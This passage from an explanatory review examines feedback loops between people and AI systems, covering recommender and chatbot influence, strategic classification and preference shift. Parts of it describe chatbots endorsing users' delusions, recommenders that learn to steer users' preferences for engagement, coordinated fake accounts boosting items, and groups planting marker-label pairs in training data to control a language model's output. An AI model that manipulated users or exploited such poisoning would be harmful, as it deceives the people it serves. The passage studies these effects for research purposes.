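| People stop using AI and rely on each other | 1.17 |

In the last row, errors would grow even without AI, since 1.3 × 0.9 is 1.17. The same is true of every unstable case in the model, because AI content replaces human conversation that would have amplified errors. The figure of 1.09 is consistent with blaming the company for retraining, the users for not checking, or people in general for amplifying each other's errors.

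Choosing between such remedies requires estimates of the separate parts, which researchers can sometimes get from a running loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) estimates each direction of influence in conversations where people and chatbots endorsed delusions. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages was the strongest and steadiest, while the person's influence on the chatbot was the most intermittent. These estimates come from observation, so hidden causes could distort them, but they could help a developer decide whether to make the chatbot less consistent with its own earlier claims or less responsive to the user's.

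The parts also differ in who can change them. In the lock-in example with 100 users and trust of 0.11, the company could lower the gain from 1.21 to 0.99 by reducing the model's trust in its users to 0.09. A single user who stopped trusting the model altogether would lower it only to 1.20.

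## Does the direction of influence depend on who adapts faster?

In the two-equation model, the person and the system each respond to the other's last value without looking ahead. A side that can foresee the other's response can often do better, and the loop then settles at a different point. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that how often each side adapts determines which side can foresee the other's response. If so, how much a feed influences its viewers may depend on whether the company retrains it every month or every hour.

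### Leaders and followers

In a *Stackelberg game*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, the leader moves first, knowing that the follower will then choose whatever is best for the follower. This choice is called the follower's *best response*. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader has made the choice that is best for the leader, given how the follower will respond. At a Nash equilibrium, nobody leads, and each party's choice is a best response to the other's. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) shows how two learning algorithms can reach a Stackelberg equilibrium in small steps. The leader has to learn more slowly than the follower and account for the follower's response in every step.

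For a small example, let *x* be how much sensational video people watch and *θ* how much of it their feed offers. People try to minimise the loss

x² + (x − θ)²

Left to themselves they would choose 0, but they dislike a feed that differs from what they want to watch. The company trains its system to minimise

(θ − 1)² + (θ − x)²

The system benefits from moving the feed, θ, towards 1, perhaps because of advertising, but it loses viewers if the feed strays too far from what they watch, x. The best responses are x = θ/2 for people and θ = (1 + x)/2 for the system.

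If the system leads, the company can replace x in its loss with θ/2, which gives (θ − 1)² + θ²/4. This is smallest at θ = 0.8, and people respond with x = 0.4. If people lead, they can replace θ in their loss with (1 + x)/2, which gives x² + (1 − x)²/4. This is smallest at x = 0.2, and the system responds with θ = 0.6.

| Who leads | People (x) | System (θ) | People's loss | System's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
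| System | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| People | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Nobody's aims differ between the rows, yet people end up twice as far from 0 when the system leads as when they lead themselves. (The middle row is the two-equation model again, with *a* and *b* both 0.5.)

People who lead have to give up short-term gains. With the feed at 0.6, moving to 0.3 would reduce their loss to 0.18 for the moment. But the feed would then move to 0.65, and their loss would rise to 0.21. Giving up the short-term gain helps them only because the system responds before they choose again.

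### Why the slower side leads

Strategic classification is the study of people who change their data to get a better decision from a model. For instance, loan applicants might sign up for many credit cards to raise their credit scores. Most earlier work assumed that the company deploys a model and people respond at once, which makes the company the leader. Zrnic and colleagues assume instead that people take time to adapt and that the company can choose to update its model either more often or less often than people adapt.

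Their first theorem is that a company that updates much more slowly than people adapt can bring the loop to the equilibrium at which the company leads. If it updates much faster, the loop goes to the equilibrium at which people lead. The faster side has time to settle on its best response between the slower side's moves, so the slower side can choose with that response in mind. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers do best to write whatever gets past it. But if the company retrains the filter every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, they face a filter that has already adapted to them for nearly the whole week, so they do better to write emails that will still get through after the retraining.

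A platform's speed and computing power can therefore make it the follower. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of ride-hailing drivers who log off together. The pricing algorithm detects a shortage and raises fares, and the drivers then log back on. An observer who saw only the fare rise and what followed would correctly conclude that the algorithm had drawn drivers back to work, but would miss that the drivers had caused the fare rise.

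If this reasoning carries over to chatbots, the same person could lead the chatbot within a conversation but follow the developer over months. A chatbot adapts to each message immediately, so a user who has learned how it responds can choose words to get the desired reply. The developer may retrain the model only every few months, so users have plenty of time to get used to each version, and the developer can plan for how they will adapt.

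### When both sides prefer people to lead

In the feed example, each side would rather lead, so each has a reason to adapt more slowly. Zrnic and colleagues point out that if both sides compete to be slower, they might never interact at all. In a zero-sum game, however, following is never worse than leading.

The paper's second main result is that both sides can prefer the same leader. Suppose a company predicts people's performance from one feature, such as a test score in standard deviations from the average, and that a weight of 1 would be right for honest scores. Everyone wants a high prediction and can inflate their score by up to 2 units. If the company leads, people inflate by the full 2 units at any positive weight, so the company cuts the weight to 0.2. Inflation then raises each prediction by 0.4. If people lead, they know that more inflation will make the company rely less on the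 score, so they inflate by only 1 unit. The company responds with a weight of 0.5, and inflation raises each prediction by 0.5. The company's loss (half the average squared error, leaving out unavoidable noise) also falls from 0.40 to 0.25, so both sides prefer that people lead.

The company in this example can change the weight but can't subtract a constant from every prediction. Subtracting a constant would undo any inflation that is the same for everyone. For logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when people lead, assuming that only people whose true label is "no" inflate their features. In their simulations, both sides did strictly better when people had a lot of room to inflate and true "yes" cases were not too common. With 90% "yes" cases, the order made no difference. They studied only these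 two kinds of model, and they say the effects on people beyond the measured losses still need study.

### Being slow is not enough

The theorem on speed assumes that the slower side learns from what happens after the faster side has responded. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) tests a machine that doesn't do this. In each of three experiments, about 20 people used a mouse or touchscreen to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their own position and on that of a machine they couldn't see, which had a different loss to minimise.

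In the first experiment, the machine repeatedly took small steps to lower its own loss, at one of seven speeds. At the fastest speed, play settled near the equilibrium at which people lead, and people did better than at the slowest speed, as the theorem would suggest. But at the slowest speed, play settled near the Nash equilibrium. The machine didn't become the leader because its steps didn't account for how people would respond. Chasnov and colleagues note that if people had also taken only steps of this kind, changing the machine's speed would not have changed where play could settle.

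In the third experiment, the machine responded immediately to every movement, in proportion to the person's position. Between trials, it adjusted that proportion to lower its loss. Play moved to the point that was best for the machine, which left people worse off even though they were still responding about as well as they could.

Suppose, in the feed example, that the company commits to the rule θ = 1.5 − x, so that the feed becomes more sensational the less sensational video people watch. People then minimise x² + (2x − 1.5)², and their best choice is 0.6, which puts the feed at 0.9. They have moved three times as far as when they led, even though the feed responds to them instantly. The company's loss falls to 0.10 and theirs rises to 0.45. The rule by which the feed responds stays fixed, so it may still be true that the slower side leads, but an observer who knew only how often the feed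 changed would wrongly conclude that people were leading.

These experiments were small. The researchers set the participants' goal and kept it visible on the screen throughout, whereas viewers of a video feed have no similar display of how well they are doing.

### Users who limit what they consume

People can also resist a system's influence by changing how much of its output they take in. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a person's opinion as a number between −1 and 1. After a click, the new opinion is a weighted average of the person's innate opinion, current opinion and the recommended content. Without a click, only the innate and current opinions count, so the person's opinion moves back toward the innate one.

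Suppose the weights after a click are 40% for the innate opinion, 20% for the current one and 40% for the recommendation. A person who starts at −1 and keeps clicking on content at +1 moves to −0.2, then −0.04, and settles at 0. That is half the distance to the recommendation, so the recommendation's influence is 0.5. If the person then stops clicking, the opinion goes to −0.67, then −0.89, and back towards −1.

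Mollabagher and Naghizadeh compare people who always click, people who click less and less until they stop, and people who cut back only when they notice that their opinion has drifted too far. With these weights, the long-run influence is 0.5 for people who always click, zero for people who gradually stop, and at most 0.1 for someone who tolerates a drift of at most 0.2. All three groups respond to a single click in the same way. The result also depends on when influence is measured, because the influence on people who gradually stop rises and then falls.

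The model assumes that people's opinions return to their innate opinions, which may not happen in reality. The proofs also assume that the platform repeats the same recommendation whatever the person does. A platform that responded to the lost clicks with more tempting videos would be harder to resist. People who cut back also miss content they would have enjoyed, and in the model cutting back is worthwhile only in some cases.

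### Users who act together

One driver who logs off a ride-hailing app won't raise fares, and one user's data hardly affects a model trained on millions of people. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) asked how large a group has to be to steer a model by coordinating changes to its members' data. The group leads in the Stackelberg sense, because its members choose their data knowing how the company will train on it.

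One possible goal is to make the model link a marker, such as an unusual symbol in a résumé, to a label that the group wants. The group's members put the marker in their own data together with that label. If a share *s* of users take part and a share *q* of ordinary data already contains the marker, then a model that classifies as well as the data allow will give marked data the desired label with a success rate of at least

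1 − q · (1 − s)/s

This assumes the worst case, in which all the ordinary data with the marker point to another label. If one ordinary résumé in 10,000 contains the symbol, a group of 0.1% of users is enough for a success rate of 90%, because marked résumés from the group outnumber ordinary ones by ten to one. A rarer marker requires a smaller group. (Hardt and colleagues later corrected the part of their analysis that deals with imperfect classifiers, which this version leaves out.)

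Experiments tested the idea on almost 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers, with a language model that tagged each one with skills. The group inserted a rare dash after every 20 words. When it could also change the skill labels in the training data, it controlled the model's output with fewer than 125 of 25,000 training résumés, or 0.5%. When it could change only the text, it needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the desired skill, or 1% to 5% of all résumés, depending on the skill. Even then, it could reliably add the skill to the model's list but not make it the top prediction.

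Music fans could have some effect with far fewer people. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) simulated this using a version of a recommender that the streaming service Deezer had deployed, trained on public Spotify playlists. Fans added one new song to each of their playlists, either just before a popular song or just after a rare one. When these fans' playlists made up less than 0.01% of the training data, the song was recommended up to 40 times as often as an average song that was equally common in the data. Putting it in the same position in every playlist had little effect. This influence was much weaker than in the résumé experiment. For the smallest groups, the song's share of recommendation lists was at most about 25 times its share of training playlists, so it appeared in fewer than one list in 400.

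*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several groups acting on one model. Suppose one group has 0.3% of users and another has 0.2%, and both happen to use the same marker. If they want the same label, they act roughly like a single group of 0.5%. If they want different labels, the larger group has a net advantage of 0.1% and the smaller one fails. Groups that don't know each other's plans can still calculate a guaranteed level of success, but it is lower.

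Companies can also make steering harder, sometimes without meaning to. Battiloro and colleagues cite a finding that differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model, can impede collective action. In the résumé experiment, less thorough training had a similar effect. Close coordination may not always be necessary, since *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) reports that simpler, less coordinated strategies can also work in realistic recommenders.

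Getting people to join is a separate problem, because outsiders may benefit too. Hardt and colleagues calculate that if taking part lowers a person's utility by 0.2 and outsiders get 60% of the benefit, joining is worthwhile only when the benefit exceeds 0.2/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Below that level, everyone would rather leave the work to others, so a group large enough to steer the model may never form, even where a small share of users would be enough.

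### What a definite measure has to specify

People who define influence as the effect of a deliberate change can make their measure definite again by stating who was able to respond to the change, as well as how long it lasted. *Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions* (2026) draws a related distinction for the rules that platforms set. In a static view, the rule causes the observed outcome, while in an adaptive view the outcome includes everyone's responses to the rule and to each other. If influence is the effect of a deliberate change, both outcomes are effects of the rule, measured under different conditions.

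In the feed example, suppose the company raises its preferred position from 1 to 2, or an experimenter takes control of the feed and holds it one unit higher. Once everything has settled, people have moved by these amounts:

| What changes | Who can respond | Shift in people |
|---|---|---|
| The feed itself, held one unit higher | People only | 0.5 |
| The company's preferred position | Both, and the system leads | 0.4 |
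| The company's preferred position | Both, and neither leads | 0.33 |
| The company's preferred position | Both, and people lead | 0.2 |

The first number is the easiest to obtain, but freezing the feed also changes who leads. If people were leading at 0.2 with the feed at 0.6, freezing the feed there would eventually bring them to 0.3, because they would no longer have a reason to hold back. An experimenter who compared them with people whose feed still adapts would attribute this 0.1 difference to the feed's content, although the content is the same for both groups.

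Being this specific makes measurements hard to compare. Two companies with the same aims and equally susceptible users could score 0.4 and 0.2 because one retrains monthly and the other hourly, so a regulator who ranked them by score would be comparing their retraining schedules. The scores would also go out of date if a company changed its schedule, and choosing a schedule is arguably one of the actions that a measure of performative power should include. Fixing one waiting period for every study wouldn't make the scores comparable, since a month might cover hundreds of updates at one company and none at another.

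Researchers could convert one number into another if they knew how strongly each side responds and which side anticipates the other. In the example, the 0.5 from the frozen feed measures how strongly people respond. Estimating the company's response requires data on how it retrains, which outsiders usually don't have.

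## How much does feedback add to the one-way effect in recommender systems?

If a system hardly responds to its users, a one-way measure of its effect on them misses little. In the two-equation model with *a* at 0.5, feedback adds about 5% to the open-loop effect when *b* is 0.1 and 67% when *b* is 0.8. Finding out which figure is closer to the truth for real systems requires data, and researchers have more of it on recommenders than on chatbots.

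Even a recommender's one-way effect is hard to measure. Analysts who counted clicks on recommendations credited recommenders with roughly 10–30% of websites' activity. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) argues that such counts probably overstate the effect, perhaps by a lot. A shopper who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway. To measure the effect, researchers need to know what people would have done without the recommendations, which is known exactly only in a simulation.

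### Simulated customers

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulates a shop using the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. The *adoption rate* is the probability that a purchase comes from the recommender's list of 20 products rather than from the customer's own choice. The researchers tried six rates from 0 to 1 with several recommenders. They ran the shop for two simulated years and retrained each recommender every month on recent purchases, including those it had prompted.

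They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every product sells equally often and approaches 1 when a few products get nearly all the sales, so a lower coefficient means more diversity. After two years, customers who always followed recommendations spread their purchases more evenly than customers who never did, with individual coefficients 11% to 35% lower, depending on the recommender. But with most recommenders, diversity across the whole shop fell, by up to 28%, because customers as a group concentrated on fewer products. The exception was the most accurate recommender, which at full adoption left the shop's overall diversity about the same as without recommendations.

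Four months later the same group seemed to reverse half of this result in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). They used a similar simulation, again with monthly retraining, and added listening data from the music service Last.fm. After two years, individual diversity was again higher at higher adoption rates, clearly for music but only slightly for Amazon. But this time the researchers also tracked each simulation month by month, and individual diversity fell steadily at every adoption rate. They concluded that the apparent gain was illusory.

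The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons, as these invented Gini coefficients illustrate:

| Customer | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows recommendations | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Always follows recommendations | 0.30 | 0.50 |

In the last month, the customer who follows recommendations makes more diverse purchases than the other customer, but both customers' purchases have become less diverse over the two years. The 2025 study compared customers with each other at the end, and the 2026 study also compared them with their earlier selves.

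Only the comparison between customers measures the recommender's effect. In the 2026 study, diversity fell even at an adoption rate of 0, where nobody follows any recommendation, so something other than the recommender must have caused at least part of the fall. A likely cause is the simulated customers' own habits, which would reinforce themselves without a recommender because 40% of the products they consider are ones they have often bought before and another 40% are popular with everyone.

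The measure may also contribute, because it covers only products that a customer has bought at least once, and the counts appear to accumulate over time. A customer who alternates between buying coffee and buying something new would have a coefficient of 0 after two purchases and 0.39 after 16 (eight of coffee and one each of eight other products), although the customer's habits haven't changed. "Illusory" therefore seems too strong. In the music data, following recommendations was still associated with more diversity after two years, though Barlacchi and colleagues found that with one recommender this came from listeners redistributing their plays among artists they already knew.

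The evidence that the loop has an effect is stronger for the Amazon shop as a whole. When customers followed more recommendations, sales became concentrated faster at first, and then the increase slowed. With one recommender, the shop's coefficient after two years was 0.71 if nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 if everyone always did.

But neither study isolates what feedback adds. An adoption rate of 0 cuts the link from the recommender to the customer, which corresponds to setting *a* to zero in the two-equation model. To isolate the feedback, the researchers would have to keep customers following recommendations but cut the link back to the recommender, for instance by not retraining it. Barlacchi and colleagues left the frequency of retraining for later work. Si's simulated A/B tests came closer to isolating the feedback, because a test without retraining missed the full effect by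 1.1 percentage points.

### Running the same platform twice

In *CoSimRec*, Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) simulated a case in which all of the influence passes through feedback. A group of coordinated accounts keeps clicking on certain items so that the recommender will show them to everyone else. The researchers ran each simulation with and without the coordinated accounts, using the same users, items, recommender and random seed (the number that determines a simulation's chance events). The promoted items were available in both runs, so any difference in how often ordinary users saw them came from the coordinated clicks and their consequences.

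The table shows how much the coordinated accounts increased the promoted items' share of ordinary users' recommendations, in percentage points:

| How the recommender ranks items | News | Films | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| By popularity | 2.6 | 14.1 | 47.0 |
| By popularity, the user's interests and other signals | 8.4 | 15.6 | 39.4 |

A random ranking doesn't depend on clicks, so the coordinated accounts have no effect on it. In the music simulation with a popularity ranking, they captured nearly half of everyone's recommendations. An analyst who held the ranking fixed would have estimated their influence at zero in every case.

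No real platform can make this comparison, because it can't rerun the same month with the same users and the same chance events that determined who was online and what they noticed. It could divide its users at random, but if the same ranking learned from both groups, each group's behavior would affect what the other saw. It would also have to identify coordinated accounts before it could remove them.

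The pairing makes the comparison exact, but only for simulated users. When Li and colleagues replaced their assumptions about clicking with a model fitted to real clicks on news, one estimated effect rose from 8.5 to 10.2 points. They say their results are not estimates for deployed platforms.

Li and colleagues also found that the effect was far from proportional to the number of fake profiles. In a further test, they added fake profiles to a film recommender and retrained it as the simulation ran. Levels of up to 15% had practically no effect, but 25% gave the promoted films about 3.5 points of extra exposure. Anyone testing only the lower levels would have concluded that this loop didn't matter. They caution that the threshold may differ under other conditions.

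### Bots that copy a person

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts to approximate the missing comparison on a real platform. From records of what a panel of Americans watched on YouTube in 2021 and 2022, they selected 125 viewing histories, 93 of them from people whose news came mostly from far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. The others followed fixed rules, such as always playing the top video in the sidebar or picking one at random from the homepage.

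The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for centrist viewers and larger for more partisan ones. The researchers concluded that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences, and that the recommender, if anything, has a moderating effect.

A second experiment measured how quickly the recommender responds when a viewer's habits change. Bots first copied a viewer of far-right videos and then switched to copying a centrist. About 30 videos after the switch, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from those of a centrist viewer, even for bots with a longer far-right history. The homepage adapted more slowly, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 videos.

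YouTube's return influence is therefore not weak, at least where the system adapts to a single viewer. To calculate the loop gain, we would also need to know how much recommendations change what people want to watch, which can't be measured with bots because they have no preferences.

This gap also affects the conclusion that the recommender is moderating. The panel members chose their videos while the recommender was running, so its earlier recommendations may have shaped the preferences that Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat as the viewers' own. In the first row of the earlier table of resting points, the person is at 1.67 and the system at 1.33. If a bot took over from this person and watched whatever the system offered, it would start at 1.33. The system would then adapt to the bot and offer 1.07, then 0.85. By the YouTube study's reasoning, this system is moderating, but the person would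 be at 1 without it, so it has made the person more extreme.

The two-equation model assumes that any content on one side of an issue pushes people further to that side. If people instead move towards the average of what they see, a feed more moderate than they are will make them more moderate, as the researchers suggest. Comparing bots can't show which assumption is right for real viewers.

The experiment also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. It covers YouTube only after a major change to its algorithm in 2019, so it doesn't rule out that the earlier algorithm made people more extreme, or that some of those people were still watching extreme videos when the panel data began.

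### Feedback within one viewing session

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes an experiment with real viewers that came close to switching the feedback on and off. Researchers gave people a YouTube video to start with, then let them choose each next video from four recommendations. People could watch up to five videos in one session. One algorithm recommended mostly videos with the same political slant as the one just watched. The other recommended an equal mix of both sides, whatever the person had chosen.

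In the two-equation model, the slanted algorithm would have a positive *b* and the balanced one a *b* of zero, so the difference between the two groups estimates how much this kind of feedback adds. The effects on polarisation were limited.

How far this applies to feedback over longer periods depends on how quickly people's views change. In the two-equation model, people respond fully in every round, and with a loop gain of 0.4, nearly all of the feedback occurs within five rounds. If views take weeks to change, a single session would miss most of the feedback.

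### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial, run in 2023 without X's involvement. X let users choose between a chronological feed, which contained only posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic feed, which added posts from other accounts and reordered everything. The researchers paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey.

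About three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. The trial therefore contained two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on for people who had not been using it and one that switched it off for people who had. The table gives the effects in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
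| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 | +0.01 |

None of the effects of switching off was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. That experiment's sample was about three times as large as the other's, so the researchers would very probably have detected a reversal as big as the original shift in views.

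Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted posts by conservatives and political activists and demoted posts by news organisations. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. People who switched away from it kept following the same accounts, so those accounts' posts still appeared in their chronological feed.

The researchers also examined what the chronological feed would have contained for people they had moved to the algorithmic one. It had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting throughout. Switching the algorithm off again would not have brought back their old feed. (This comparison comes from the minority of participants who installed a browser extension, so the figure is imprecise.)

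A trial that only switches an algorithm off can therefore understate how much the algorithm has already influenced people. Suppose an algorithm shifts someone's views by 10 points, of which 2 come from the posts it selects each day and 8 from accounts the person started following because of it. Switching the algorithm on for long enough would reveal all 10 points, but switching it off would reverse only 2, because the person would still follow those accounts. The two-equation model can't represent this, because everyone in it returns to their starting point once a push ends.

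The same problem affects the interpretation of a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta, which owns both, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the algorithms may still have changed those attitudes before the study. They add that paying people to leave Facebook in 2018 did reduce political polarisation, perhaps because people who leave also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow. The Meta result is equally consistent with the algorithms never having affected political attitudes, since nobody in that study switched from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one.

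### How sure is the explanation?

The participants in the two halves of the X trial had chosen different feeds beforehand. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and used X more. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but the groups may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't observe. For example, people who choose a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm than people who never change the default.

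It is also unclear whether newly followed accounts can explain the whole shift in views. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. If the entire average shift of 0.12 standard deviations had come from those extra 3.7% of people, each would have had to move by more than three standard deviations on average, which is implausible. People who already followed conservative accounts may have followed more of them. Or people may have kept their new opinions for a while without further influence. In the persuasion trials described earlier, opinions had mostly returned to their old level by about ten months, but seven weeks may be too short for that.

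Researchers could test these explanations by switching the algorithm on for a randomly chosen group and then switching it off for half of them. If that half's views did not change after the algorithm was switched off, differences between people who prefer different feeds could not be the reason. Removing the newly followed accounts for some of them would then show how much the lasting effect depends on those accounts.

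### What the X trial includes, and what it leaves out

Part of the effect of switching on the algorithm already comes from feedback. People responded to the algorithm by following new accounts, and those accounts changed what appeared in their feeds. The algorithm could also adapt to each participant's clicks during the seven weeks. A one-day trial would have missed both, so the estimate of 0.12 lies somewhere between an open-loop effect and a full closed-loop effect.

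Like other small trials, this one leaves out most of the feedback through retraining. If X moved everyone from the chronological to the algorithmic feed, users would follow and click on more conservative accounts, and a model trained on those clicks might recommend such accounts more widely. The total effect could then exceed 0.12, but it could also be smaller if, for instance, many users tired of political posts and stopped clicking on them.

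A platform could estimate how much feedback adds by keeping two models up to date, one trained on data from people who see its recommendations and one trained only on data from people with a chronological feed. Both would learn about new posts and accounts, but only the first would learn from reactions to its own recommendations. The people with a chronological feed would have to be similar to the others and not already influenced by the algorithm. Such people may be hard to find on X, where three-quarters of the participants had started on the algorithmic feed and people who switched away kept following the same accounts.

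## Whose preferences count when the system changes them?

A recommender can change what people want as well as what they watch. Such a *preference shift* is hard to judge, because the same person can judge the system one way before the shift and the opposite way after it. It is also hard to measure, because measuring it requires a *baseline*, meaning what people want without the system's influence, and people who have used a system for years may have moved far from theirs.

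In the two-equation model, a researcher who first measures the person's preference after it has settled at 1.67, and takes that as the person's own preference, will report a shift of zero instead of 0.67. Updating the baseline regularly doesn't help. A rule that lets a platform move its users' tastes by at most one point a month, measured from the month before, allows a shift of up to twelve points in a year.

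### Why changing users can pay

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave an early statement of the problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can score higher by steering its users towards more predictable tastes, even if its engineers wanted only better predictions.

The same applies to a recommender trained for long-term engagement. Suppose a viewer with broad tastes gets ten recommendations a day and clicks on five. The system then recommends a single topic for a week. The viewer clicks on only three a day that week, but develops a strong interest in the topic and clicks on eight a day from then on. The platform loses 14 clicks during the week and gains three a day afterwards, so it is ahead by the fifth day after the week ends. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, strengthens whatever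 behaviour led to a high total reward. If that total covers a month of clicks, training can strengthen the behaviour of recommending a single topic for a week, even if nobody intended it.

Training doesn't always teach a system to act on such an incentive. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if the learning method behaves as though it were absent, and they built a small prediction task to find out when that changes. A model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on one number but removes all the variance of the other, so it can lower the total error.

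Models trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this opportunity. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several models side by side and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. The resulting models often did exploit the opportunity, because the procedure compares models after many rounds and so favours those that have made their own later data easier to predict. In a simulated news recommender, adding population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Because the researchers had built drifting interests into the simulation, it shows how a change in training can increase drift but doesn't measure how easily real people's interests change.

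One attempted remedy was to rotate models among several copies of the environment, so that no model would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the prediction task but not in the news recommender.

Removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences is different from rewarding it for keeping them the same. Krueger and colleagues often prefer removing the incentive, because they don't want to prevent people from changing their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

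### Estimating what people would have wanted

A recommender with no incentive to change people may still change them, since any selection of content can have some effect. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed that companies estimate how a recommender would shift people's preferences before they deploy it.

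The researchers represent a user's preferences and each item of content as arrows of equal length. An item's engagement value is 1 if its arrow points the same way as the user's, 0 if the two are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposed. A platform's logs contain only what it offered and what the user chose, so the preferences have to be inferred. To do this, they trained a neural network to predict each choice. The network estimates the user's preferences from the history so far, and a fixed formula uses that estimate to calculate the probability of choosing each item on offer, which is higher for items with higher engagement value.

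The fixed formula is a strong assumption, but without a fixed formula, the same clicks would fit many combinations of tastes and habits of choosing. A company could partly check the formula by measuring how well it predicts users' choices, because in the researchers' tests a wrong formula also made those predictions worse.

The trained network can simulate how a user's preferences might change under a recommender that nobody has deployed. The new recommender makes a recommendation, and the network samples a likely choice by the user. Both are added to a simulated history, which the network uses to estimate the user's next preferences. Repeating the simulation many times gives a range of possible futures.

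For existing users, this starts too late, because earlier recommendations may already have changed their preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a second network to infer a user's initial preferences from their later behaviour. A third network then simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. However, this method recovers only the initial preferences, not everything else in the user's mind that might affect how those preferences develop.

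### A penalty for leaving the safe region

Carroll and colleagues chose two *safe shifts* in users' preferences, which they trusted not to be especially harmful, and treated large departures from them as suspect. They didn't try to define a good shift. One safe shift is no shift, so users keep their initial preferences. The other is natural drift, which would ideally be how a user's preferences would develop with access to all content and the ability to process it. Since no such user exists, the researchers instead used the preferences a person would develop with random recommendations.

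Their measure of departure from a safe shift is

D = sum over t of the average of (x_t · u_t − x_t · s_t)

Here x_t is the item the user chose at time t, u_t is the user's preferences under the recommender being tested, and s_t is the preferences the user would have had under the safe shift. The dot stands for engagement value. D is large when the chosen items suit the preferences users have under the recommender but not the ones they would have had under the safe shift. To penalise such departures, the researchers trained the recommender to maximise the sum of three scores. These value the same choices by the preferences the recommender produces, by users' initial preferences, and by the preferences that natural drift would produce.

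They tested the method on simulated users whose tastes lie on a circle. The users start near 130 degrees, and their choices are most predictable near 80 and 270 degrees, especially 270. Their tastes naturally drift mostly towards 80 degrees, but an ordinary recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed them towards 270. The table compares this recommender with a short-term version, which considers only the next choice, and with penalised versions of both.

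| Recommender | By the preferences it produced | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender scored best of the four when judged by the preferences it had produced, and worst when judged by either baseline. Its baseline scores were low because an item at 270 degrees has a value of 1 for a user who has moved there, but −0.77 for the same user at 130 degrees and −0.98 for one who has drifted to 80 degrees.

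The penalty worked as intended, but it reduced engagement by about 30%. The paper describes this reduction as slight, though a company might disagree. The penalised long-term recommender also served users' initial preferences better than their current ones (scoring 6.21 against 5.28).

For these results, the researchers used the simulation's true rules for how preferences change. A long-term recommender trained with the learned model instead did nearly as well, with scores of 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. But the learned model was less reliable for measuring preference shifts. It estimated the unpenalised long-term recommender's two baseline scores at 1.28 and 2.05, when the true scores were −0.08 and −1.09. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, but a company that relied on it would have greatly underestimated the shift.

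The network might do less well on real data. In half of the simulated logs, users saw an unbiased selection four times out of five, which gave the network plenty of evidence about how users behave when recommendations are nearly random. Few platforms are likely to have such records. Carroll and colleagues also say that they designed the simulation so that manipulating users would be rewarded, and that real users probably change in more complicated ways.

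### A decision process in which the person changes

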